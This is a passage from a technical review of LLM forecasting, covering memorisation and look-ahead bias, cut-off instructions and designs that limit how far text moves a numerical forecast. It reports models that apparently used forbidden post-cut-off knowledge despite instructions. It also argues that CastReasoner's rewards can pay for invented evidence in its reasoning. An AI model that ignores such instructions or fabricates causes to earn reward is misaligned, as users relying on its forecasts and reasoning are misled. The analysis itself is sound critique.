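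where $F(x)$ is the share of forecasts at or below $x$. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, they pooled the 200 forecasts, split them at random 10,000 times and counted how often the random groups differed as much.

All three models failed both tests for all three quantities, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates. The next table shows example answers from Test I for two dates with large differences.

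| Model | Interest rate, figures from November 2008: real date | Fake date | Growth, figures from May 2021: real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | −0.8% |

Each entry is one answer out of 100, so the table illustrates the shifts but does not measure their average size. The economic figures for the two dates were similar, with weak growth, high inflation and very low interest rates. The models usually treated them as the start of a recession when the date given was 2008, and as a recovery from the pandemic when it was 2021. The example answers for 2030 mostly describe stagnation with high inflation.

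The date mattered less when the answer could be inferred from the figures alone. For most of 2009, the interest rate was already zero and the economy was shrinking, and Kimi-K2's and Qwen3's interest-rate forecasts in Test II were indistinguishable across the two versions.

### Disobedience and recall of the outcome

Failing Test I shows that a model used information from after the cut-off, but does not show that it recalled the outcome. In the 2008 example, Kimi-K2 mentioned that share prices had fallen 40% from their 2007 peaks. The prompt allowed knowledge only until November 2005, but any forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the fall. When Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the answers for the two dates in the table, they found few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

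Qwen3's answer for 2008 shows how hard the instruction is to follow. The model listed the collapse of Lehman Brothers among the events it was not allowed to consider, then reasoned that an interest rate of 1% with such high inflation suggested "exceptional conditions". DeepSeek-V3.1 mentioned no forbidden event in its answer, which reads like ordinary reasoning from the three figures. The only reason to suspect that it used what it remembered is that it drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures for 2030.

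One answer in Test II did openly use knowledge of later events. Forecasting from August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". It still predicted inflation of 2.1% for July 2009, when prices were about 2% lower than a year before. A forecast can therefore contain leaked knowledge and still be inaccurate.

A model that follows the instruction might also respond to the stated date itself. Its knowledge would be 28 years old in 2030 but only three years old in 2005, and the economy would probably change more over the longer period. To test this, the researchers set the cut-off at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the stated date up to 2035. Most of the differences between these forecasts were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Qwen3 was a partial exception because its growth forecasts depended on the month. Comparing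 the same months removed that effect, but large differences between real and fake dates remained. Sensitivity to dates therefore explains some of the failures but probably not most of them.

These results cover one prompt and three models that did not reason at length before answering, so newer models may follow the instruction better. But a model could pass the tests without following the instruction, if it used the forbidden knowledge in both versions and produced the same forecasts.

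### Where cut-off instructions help

Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that such instructions work in some tasks. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether they could make a model set aside its knowledge of facts, word meanings, and events that affect the answer only indirectly. It reports that the instructions have both potential and limitations.

Forecasting is closest to the indirect case, where later knowledge affects an answer without being stated. A model can easily avoid naming the winner of an election it should not know about, but its growth forecast may still reflect a later crisis. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes two prompts based on recall that kept three models to a cut-off better than asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on questions with indirect links. The wording of the instruction therefore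 matters, but an improvement on historical questions does not establish that a forecast is free of hindsight.

### Measuring the effect of recall

Researchers can estimate how much memory contributes to a forecast instead of trying to suppress it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this in two steps. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B receives only a company's name and a date, and must answer whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, or "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" is called the lookahead propensity, or LAP. Kodak's shares rose by roughly 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a government loan, and the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for that date.

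In the second step, a regression relates outcomes to the forecasts that the model made from news headlines:

$$Y = \beta_1 \hat{\mu} + \beta_2\,\text{LAP} + \beta_3\,(\text{LAP} \times \hat{\mu}) + \epsilon$$

$Y$ is the next day's return and $\hat{\mu}$ is the forecast, coded 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. A forecast one step more positive goes with a return higher by $\beta_1 + \beta_3\,\text{LAP}$. If the model relies only on the headline, its forecasts should predict returns equally well whether or not it remembers the day, and $\beta_3$ should be about zero. A positive $\beta_3$ suggests memory is improving the forecasts.

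With 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, $\beta_1$ was 0.141 and $\beta_3$ was 0.162, in percentage points. A forecast one step more favorable was therefore associated with an extra return of 0.14 percentage points when the model recalled nothing and 0.30 when it was fully confident in its recall of the outcome. A second test, on companies' capital spending, found a weaker effect in the same direction.

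Models remember heavily reported days best, and share prices may react more strongly to news on those days, which would also make $\beta_3$ positive. This explanation does not as easily explain why the model's recalled direction predicted returns even without a headline, but only in the half of cases with the higher LAP.

In 2024, after the training data ended, $\beta_3$ was no longer statistically significant. This is weak support because the LAP barely varied that year, staying below 0.0001 for every query. Forecasts from headlines still predicted returns in 2024, with an extra 0.44% per step, which is more informative. Memory had probably inflated the earlier results, but the model also had some real ability to interpret headlines.

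An average effect does not show which individual forecasts to discard. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to identify them with membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The scores seemed to distinguish models that had seen a given date from models that had not. But when the researchers adjusted for each model's usual score level, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Filtering forecasts by these scores did not improve trading results, and they withdrew an earlier version's claim that it did. All seven models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

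### Removing names and dates

A researcher can also remove identifying details from the text, but the model may still recognise the company and period it describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced names, places, dates and numbers in transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results, and asked GPT-4o to identify the calls. It named the right company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

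These are among the most widely discussed companies in the world, but the model also identified a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen from the first quarter of 2018. The edited text still mentioned design centres, a backlog of retail orders and a recent change in tax law, which together narrow the possibilities considerably. Recognising a company gives the model a way to recall what happened next, but does not prove that it does so.

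More thorough editing removes more of the information a forecaster needs. Without the figures in a report on fuel prices, a model cannot tell whether crude oil fell by one dollar or by twenty, and without the date it cannot allow for the season. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which this loss of information could do more harm than the look-ahead bias the editing was meant to prevent.

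Other results are more favourable to editing. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, one earlier study found that edited text predicted returns about as well as the original. In another, headlines without company names gave better forecasts than the originals, even for dates within the training data. The researchers attributed this to general knowledge about a company distracting the model from the news. How much editing weakens a forecast therefore depends on how much of the useful information is in the names and numbers.

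The best case for leaving out dates comes from Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*. GPT-4o received 174,820 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, each with the actual, previous and expected value but no date, and judged whether the currency would strengthen or weaken. A trading strategy based on these judgements had a Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, above 0.7. Izadyar then ran four tests for memorisation:

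- Asked to name the year of each release, GPT-4o was right in 5.7% of its guesses, averaged over the years. Guessing at random among 29 years would give 3.4%.
- GPT-4o's judgements did not shift relative to those of GPT-3.5 in the two years that only GPT-4o's training data covered.
- The model could not state the historical correlations of inflation and unemployment with later currency returns. It gave widely varying answers when asked 1,000 times.
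- A portfolio based on what the model said it remembered about each month's exchange rates had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, but its returns did not account for those of the main strategy.

The fourth test is the most persuasive. The model clearly remembered some exchange rates, since the portfolio did well between 2008 and 2023 and earned little after the training data ended. Yet the main strategy's returns were, if anything, slightly negatively related to the portfolio's. The model apparently could not use what it remembered because the input did not identify the month.

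The other tests are weaker. The comparison with GPT-3.5 covers only two years, and its main regression would detect a change in average optimism but not better recall of which currencies rose. A model may also have learned a historical pattern without being able to state it as a correlation. The approach suits short, standardised data releases better than news stories, which usually reveal their period through the people and events they mention.

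### Testing on later events

A model cannot recall an outcome that did not exist when its training ended. If it forecasts such an outcome correctly, it must have done so through skill, luck or information it received after training, for example from a search engine. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend using only outcomes from after a model's release date, because its official training cutoff is often inexact. Lin and colleagues' leakage check for *TiMi* used the same idea.

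The drawback is the small number of outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against testing mainly on past dates and adding a short later period as a check, because the later sample is too small to distinguish skill from undetected memory. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) instead collects forecasts of US economic indicators before the official figures are released, so every new figure adds a clean test. Collecting enough figures takes time, and developers may replace the model before the test ends.

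Training separate models on text up to a fixed date avoids the wait. *DatedGPT* (2026) consists of twelve models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. They have only 1.3 billion parameters each, so their results may not carry over to leading models. Roy and colleagues describe a comparison by He and colleagues in which models of this kind predicted returns from news about as well as a much larger conventional model. He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. The bias therefore seems to vary by task, from modest for next-day returns to overwhelming for past GDP figures.

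Testing on later events does not prevent a model from misremembering earlier ones. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that models' forecasts differed from market forecasts mainly when the models confidently recalled false facts about the recent past, rather than when they recalled nothing. This is an association, and market forecasts can also be wrong. But a model that misremembers last year's inflation rate may well base next year's forecast on the wrong figure. Supplying the correct figure in the prompt would address that error more directly than telling the model to forget.

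## What limits over-reading besides the wording of the prompt?

A developer can also limit errors by restricting how the language model's answer can affect the forecast. For example, the model might only edit an existing forecast, choose among forecasts it did not write, or share control with a numerical model. These restrictions can help even when the model misreads the text, but they also limit how much it can improve the forecast when it reads correctly. Researchers tested three of the four designs below on the *Context is Key* benchmark, where this drawback is easiest to see.

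### How Context is Key scores a forecast

Williams and colleagues wrote the text for all 71 tasks by hand, and in some tasks they changed the numbers to match it. For example, they set withdrawals to zero for a cash machine that nobody can reach. Because the text is always relevant, the benchmark measures whether a design lets useful information affect the forecast, but not how well the design protects against bad information.

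The score builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a spread of forecasts is from the outcome. For a single forecast, it equals the absolute error. Williams and colleagues collect 25 forecasts for each version of a task and calculate

$$\text{Score} = \alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{inside}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{CRPS}}_{\text{outside}} + 10 \times \text{CRPS}(v, 0)\right]$$

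"Inside" means the time steps the text concerns, and "outside" means all others. The quantity $v$ is the amount by which a forecast breaks a limit stated in the text, such as a maximum value, and $\alpha$ puts tasks with different units on the same scale. Lower scores are better. If the text concerns the whole horizon, all steps count equally.

If the cash machine is closed for 7 days of a 56-day forecast, those 7 days make up half of the score, so each counts seven times as much as any other day. The other half comes from the remaining 49 days, so a model loses points if it over-reads how long the effect lasts and keeps withdrawals at zero after the machine reopens.

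Some forecasts were wrong by enormous amounts. Williams and colleagues call a forecast a significant failure if it misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap its score at 5. Even with this cap, a few failures can dominate the average. If all tasks had equal weight, a single task with a score of 5 would add 0.07 to the average.

GPT-4o had the best average rank of the methods tested, but its average score was worse than Llama-3.1-405B's (0.274 compared with 0.159, where lower is better). One of its failures came on a task whose text contained numbers in scientific notation. Such failures made the average score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worse with the text than without it. These models date from 2024 and newer ones score much better, but a developer might still want a firm limit on what the language model can do, because a system that is usually right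 can be too risky to use if it is occasionally wrong by a factor of ten.

### Correcting an existing forecast

Ashok and colleagues tested two ways of having a language model correct a numerical model's forecast. In the first, the language model receives only the median of the numerical forecasts and corrects it many times, which produces a new spread. In the second, it corrects each sampled forecast separately, which preserves more of the original spread. The table gives scores on *Context is Key* for some of the 17 models they tested. The starting forecasts came from Lag-Llama, a time-series foundation model, and scored 0.382 before any correction.

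| Language model | Writes the forecast itself | Corrects the median | Corrects each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 | 0.344 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.401 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.173 | 0.278 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.299 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.130 |

Ashok and colleagues report that correction gave the best score for 13 of the 17 models. This count favours correction, because it compares one direct forecast with the best of six corrected versions (two methods, each with three numerical models). If the version had been chosen in advance, correcting each Lag-Llama sample would have beaten the direct forecast for 11 of the 17 models. Correcting samples from ARIMA, an older statistical method, would have done so for only two. The results therefore depend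 heavily on the starting forecast, and the researchers recommend choosing the numerical model that performs best on data without text.

Correction mainly helps models that make large mistakes on their own. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when they corrected Lag-Llama's forecasts than when they wrote their own. When they corrected each sample from Chronos, another foundation model, both scored 0.110, about the same as when they wrote forecasts directly. Chronos's own forecasts scored 0.492, which is less accurate than Lag-Llama's, so the most accurate starting forecast is not always the best one to correct.

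The prompt asks the model to change only the parts of the forecast that the text concerns, but nothing in the method enforces this. When correcting each sample of Lag-Llama's forecast, six of the seven open models with 8 billion or fewer parameters made the forecast worse, and the seventh left its score unchanged. A program could restore the original values outside the period that the text concerns, but a person or another model would first have to identify that period.

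Ashok and colleagues also tried two strategies that leave the model free to write any number. The first, adding one solved example of the same kind of task, improved 14 of 16 models, including GPT-4o by 48%. An example can show how large an effect to expect, which is hard to state as a general rule. The second strategy sends only difficult tasks to a large model. When Qwen2.5-0.5B rated the difficulty of each task and the hardest fifth went to Llama-3.1-405B, the average score improved from 0.592 to 0.316 (lower is better).

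### Choosing among numerical forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues' planner restricts the language model more firmly, since it only lets the language model rank and score a numerical model's forecasts. The system divides the horizon into up to eight segments, with eight possible continuations for each. It converts the language model's ranking into probabilities that guide which continuation it tries, with about 63% for the top-ranked one and about 23% for the second. In each of 64 rounds, the numerical model completes the chosen path to the end of the horizon, and the language model's score for that path changes how strongly the system favors each choice along it in later rounds.

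The scoring prompt includes a rule against over-reading how long an effect lasts. If the text makes a claim about certain dates, values outside those dates "are never evidence for or against it". The system also treats an unreadable ranking as a judgment that the text is irrelevant, so a formatting mistake cannot affect the choice for that stretch.

When the system needs a single forecast, it takes the five highest-scoring paths and returns the one closest to the centre of all 64. This makes it less likely to return an extreme path because of one mistaken high score. The scoring step also uses the text, so the text can still influence the result after the model has labelled it irrelevant to a stretch.

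The planner improved on the numerical model alone by about 1–6% on *Context is Key*, depending on which models it combined. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.220 when it reasoned step by step and wrote the numbers itself, compared with the planner's best score of 0.245 (lower is better). But three other small models that did the same were 27–134% worse than the better of the two numerical models alone.

Its reported gains on *Time-MMD* are larger, with an error up to 60% lower than that of Chronos, but much of that difference may have nothing to do with the text. Nguyen and colleagues compare the planner's choice with a single random path from Chronos, and a path near the middle of 64 will usually be more accurate than a random one even if no model reads the text. With TimesFM, a foundation model whose paths vary less, the gain was about 10%. Removing the ranking step there lowered the error slightly,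 from 0.772 to 0.751, and the language model's scores for TimesFM's paths were barely related to their accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues added real sentences from other tasks to each text, leaving the useful information in place. The error rose by about 20% when the language model wrote the forecast directly and by about 29% when it reasoned first. Both methods became less accurate than a numerical model without text. The planner's error rose by only about 2%, and the planner remained more accurate than the numerical model alone.

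This result supports the design, but the text had improved the planner's forecasts only slightly, so there was also less improvement to lose. With Chronos and Qwen2.5-7B, the text had lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.260. A 2% rise from there would cancel more than a third of that improvement.

The search is also slow. The planner calls the language model more than 100 times for each forecast and takes 80 to 121 seconds on the researchers' hardware. A direct forecast takes one call and about half a second.

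### Trusting the language model when its answers agree

Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, let the language model write a forecast but treat it as advice. In their system, CoCo, the small language model Qwen3-4B reads the text and the past values and makes five forecasts. The time-series foundation model Chronos-2 then receives the past values, the median of the five forecasts, and a measure of how much they disagree at each future step:

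$$c_{t+j} = \frac{\text{Var}\left(m_{t+j}^{(1)}, \dots, m_{t+j}^{(5)}\right)}{\text{Var}(x_{\text{history}})}$$

Here $m_{t+j}^{(i)}$ is run $i$'s prediction for $j$ steps ahead, and $x_{\text{history}}$ denotes the past values. A low $c$ means the runs agree, which CoCo treats as confidence. Dividing by the variance of the history makes $c$ independent of the units.

Suppose influenza accounted for 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2% of clinic visits in the past five weeks, which gives a variance of 0.02. A language model reads the alarming report about the hospital ward and makes five forecasts for the third week ahead, when the true share will be 2.2%. The table compares two possible sets of forecasts.

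| Five forecasts | Median | Variance | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 3.1, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The second set is further from the truth but looks much more trustworthy, because the model misreads the report the same way every time. Repeated runs can reveal that a model is unsure, but not that it is consistently wrong. The divisor can also mislead, because a steep trend in the past values would increase their variance and make the same disagreement between runs look like greater confidence.

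For CoCo, Ram and colleagues first trained the language model, rewarding forecasts that made Chronos-2 more accurate. They then trained Chronos-2 to combine the language model's forecast and the confidence measure $c$ with the past values, instead of setting a fixed rule for using $c$.

Averaged over 30 datasets, CoCo's MAE was 0.719 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.745 for the original Chronos-2 and 0.836 for GPT-4o forecasting directly. A fairer comparison is with a version of Chronos-2 that had the same additional training data but no text. Its MAE was 0.738, so CoCo's error was 2.6% lower. On *Time-MMD*, this text-free version was marginally better than CoCo at all three history lengths the researchers chose, but CoCo was better under the dataset's original settings.

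The confidence measure contributed a small part of the gain. With both models trained, the language model's forecast alone improved accuracy by 2.6% over the original Chronos-2, and adding the confidence measure raised the improvement to 3.4%.

Ram and colleagues also sorted the forecasts by whether the text had made the language model's own forecast better or worse. CoCo beat Chronos-2 where the text had helped, most clearly when the five runs agreed. It did worse than Chronos-2 where the text had made the language model's forecast worse, and in those cases agreement between the runs was harmful. The researchers call the confidence measure an effective gate, but it works as one only when the text is useful, which nobody can know until the outcome arrives.

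The training data may add to this problem. To get enough examples, the researchers had a language model write news-like notes for more than 36,000 time series. That model could see the future values, so many of the notes contain correct hints about them. Two models trained on these notes may learn to rely on text more than real news warrants.

In a test of altered text, the language model responded mainly to changes in meaning. Rewording the text changed the error of the model's own forecast by only 0.3%, and reordering the sentences changed it by 1%. Using text from other datasets changed it by 5%, and using misleading text changed it by 8%. One would expect this order if the model uses the meaning of the text. By contrast, rewording harmed *TiMi*'s forecasts of gasoline prices and unemployment more than misleading reports did. These figures describe the language model before Chronos-2 processes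 its output, but Ram and colleagues acknowledge that Chronos-2 cannot fully correct output that is confidently wrong.

CoCo's results on *Context is Key* show how much accuracy a restriction can lose when the text is reliable. Chronos-2 alone scored 0.265 (lower is better), and the trained language model scored 0.161 when it reasoned and wrote the forecast itself. Combining the two gave 0.256, which kept less than a tenth of the language model's advantage over Chronos-2.

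### Training a model to leave a forecast alone

Gao and colleagues trained a language model, CastReasoner, to decide how much of an existing forecast to keep. Given a forecast from Chronos-2, it writes an analysis of the evidence, a decision to retain, revise or reconstruct the forecast, an explanation of its method, and finally all the forecast values. The context is mostly numbers, such as weather forecasts, with calendar details and notes on the subject. It includes no news, so the results show whether a model can learn to avoid unwarranted revisions, but not how well it would handle rumours.

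The training had two stages. First, the model imitated 2,000 examples by four stronger models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers chose examples that had accurate forecasts and were not too hard for the smaller model to learn from. Then came reinforcement learning with five rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + V\left(R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{baseline}} + R_{\text{interval}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}\right)$$

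$V$ is 1 if the reply has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The table describes each reward and shows how much the MAE rose on three datasets when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version without that reward.

| Reward | How the model gains or loses | Electricity demand | Wind power | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Loses more the larger its forecast error | +79% | +63% | +85% |
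| Baseline | Gains by clearly beating the best of four simple forecasts | +9% | +7% | +19% |
| Interval | Gains by improving the forecast where the context matters | +9% | +5% | +13% |
| Reasoning | Gains if its reasoning resembles a successful example | +5% | +4% | +6% |
| Format | Loses a point for an invalid reply | +1% | +0.4% | +6% |

The interval reward is the most relevant to over-reading. Before training, another language model reads the context, without seeing the outcome, and marks the periods it should affect. The reward is then

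$$R_{\text{interval}} = 0.2\sum_k w_k \Delta_k - 0.1\,D$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the reduction in error within marked period $k$, compared with the existing forecast, and $w_k$ is that period's share of all the marked time. $D$ is any increase in error outside the marked periods. A model that correctly predicts higher electricity demand on a hot afternoon, but also raises the forecast for the following night, loses part of its reward if the night turns out normal.

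The trained model, CastReasoner, often left forecasts unchanged. Gao and colleagues had the four stronger models vote on how much of each test period the context should affect. When the vote was that the context held no useful evidence, CastReasoner kept the existing forecast 78.8% of the time. When the evidence concerned only part of the period, it revised the forecast 65.9% of the time. The changes it made despite a vote of no useful evidence did not make the forecasts worse on average, so some of them may have been justified by evidence that the stronger models missed.

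CastReasoner had the lowest error on all eight datasets in the main comparison. On wind power, the largest version's error was 37.5% lower than that of the Chronos-2 forecasts it started from. Imitating the examples mattered more than the reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, the smaller version's error rose by 24–53% on the three datasets in the table, and without reinforcement learning it rose by 5–17%.

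### Do the rewards check the evidence?

None of CastReasoner's five rewards checks whether the evidence cited in its reasoning is in the input, although Gao and colleagues call that reasoning "evidence-grounded". The format reward checks only that the reply has the required parts and enough numbers. The accuracy and baseline rewards depend only on the forecast values. The interval reward uses another model's reading of the context, but it also scores only those values.

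Only the reasoning reward depends on what the model writes about the evidence. It measures how similar the text is to the reasoning in a set of examples, so a false statement can still score well. The researchers chose examples whose forecasts beat the existing one, and the reasoning in those examples could itself contain an invented cause. Because the reasoning reward is at most 0.02, a model that invents a heatwave and happens to forecast demand correctly can earn nearly the full reward. CoCo's training can also reward invented causes, because its reward depends only on the error of the final forecast.

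Checking the evidence would be easier here than with news. If CastReasoner writes that the afternoon temperature will reach 35 degrees, a program can look up that figure in the input and withhold the reward if it is wrong. Checking whether 35 degrees justifies the predicted rise in demand is harder, because the size of the rise is a matter of judgement and can't be looked up in the input.

False reasoning can affect the forecast. Gao and colleagues altered the model's written reasoning while keeping the inputs the same. Removing the reasoning raised the MAE by 3–10% on the three datasets, shuffling it by 6–21%, and replacing it with corrupted reasoning by 8–26%. Corrupted reasoning was worse than none, so the model uses what it has written when it produces the numbers.

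The effect of corrupting the reasoning varies by dataset. It cancelled roughly three quarters of CastReasoner's advantage over Chronos-2 on electricity demand and roughly two thirds on air quality, but only about an eighth on wind power. On wind power, the model seems to get most of its accuracy directly from the weather figures in the input, regardless of its explanation.

### What each design limits

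The table compares these designs with two simpler ones. Wang and colleagues selected the news first, and Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each article.

| Design | What it limits | What a misreading can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the news | The text that reaches the forecaster | Distort the forecast through any story that passes the filter |
| One forecast per article | The weight of each article | Shift the result if most articles mislead in the same direction |
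| Correction (Ashok and colleagues) | The size of the change, but only by instruction | Change any value |
| Planner (Nguyen and colleagues) | The forecasts the model may choose from | Select the worst path that the numerical model proposed |
| CoCo (Ram and colleagues) | The weight of the model's forecast | Mislead Chronos-2 if the runs agree |
| CastReasoner (Gao and colleagues) | The size of the change, through training | Replace the whole forecast |

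Only the planner sets a limit that the language model cannot exceed, and it also has the strongest result with irrelevant text. But the tests of the planner and CoCo with altered text are not directly comparable. Nguyen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to useful text, while Ram and colleagues also replaced the text entirely and measured only the language model's own forecast. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the context but added nothing irrelevant or misleading.

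None of the four designs sets a fixed numerical limit on how far the text can move a forecast, although a program could easily enforce one. In the influenza example, the numerical forecast for the third week was 2.0% and the language model's was 3.2%. A limit of 0.3 percentage points would make the final forecast 2.3%, which misses the outcome by 0.1 points instead of 1.0. A similar limit would do harm in the cash-machine task, where the correct response to the text is to cut the forecast to zero. A sensible limit would have to depend on the kind of text as well as on the series, because a confirmed closure notice justifies a much larger change than a report about one hospital ward.
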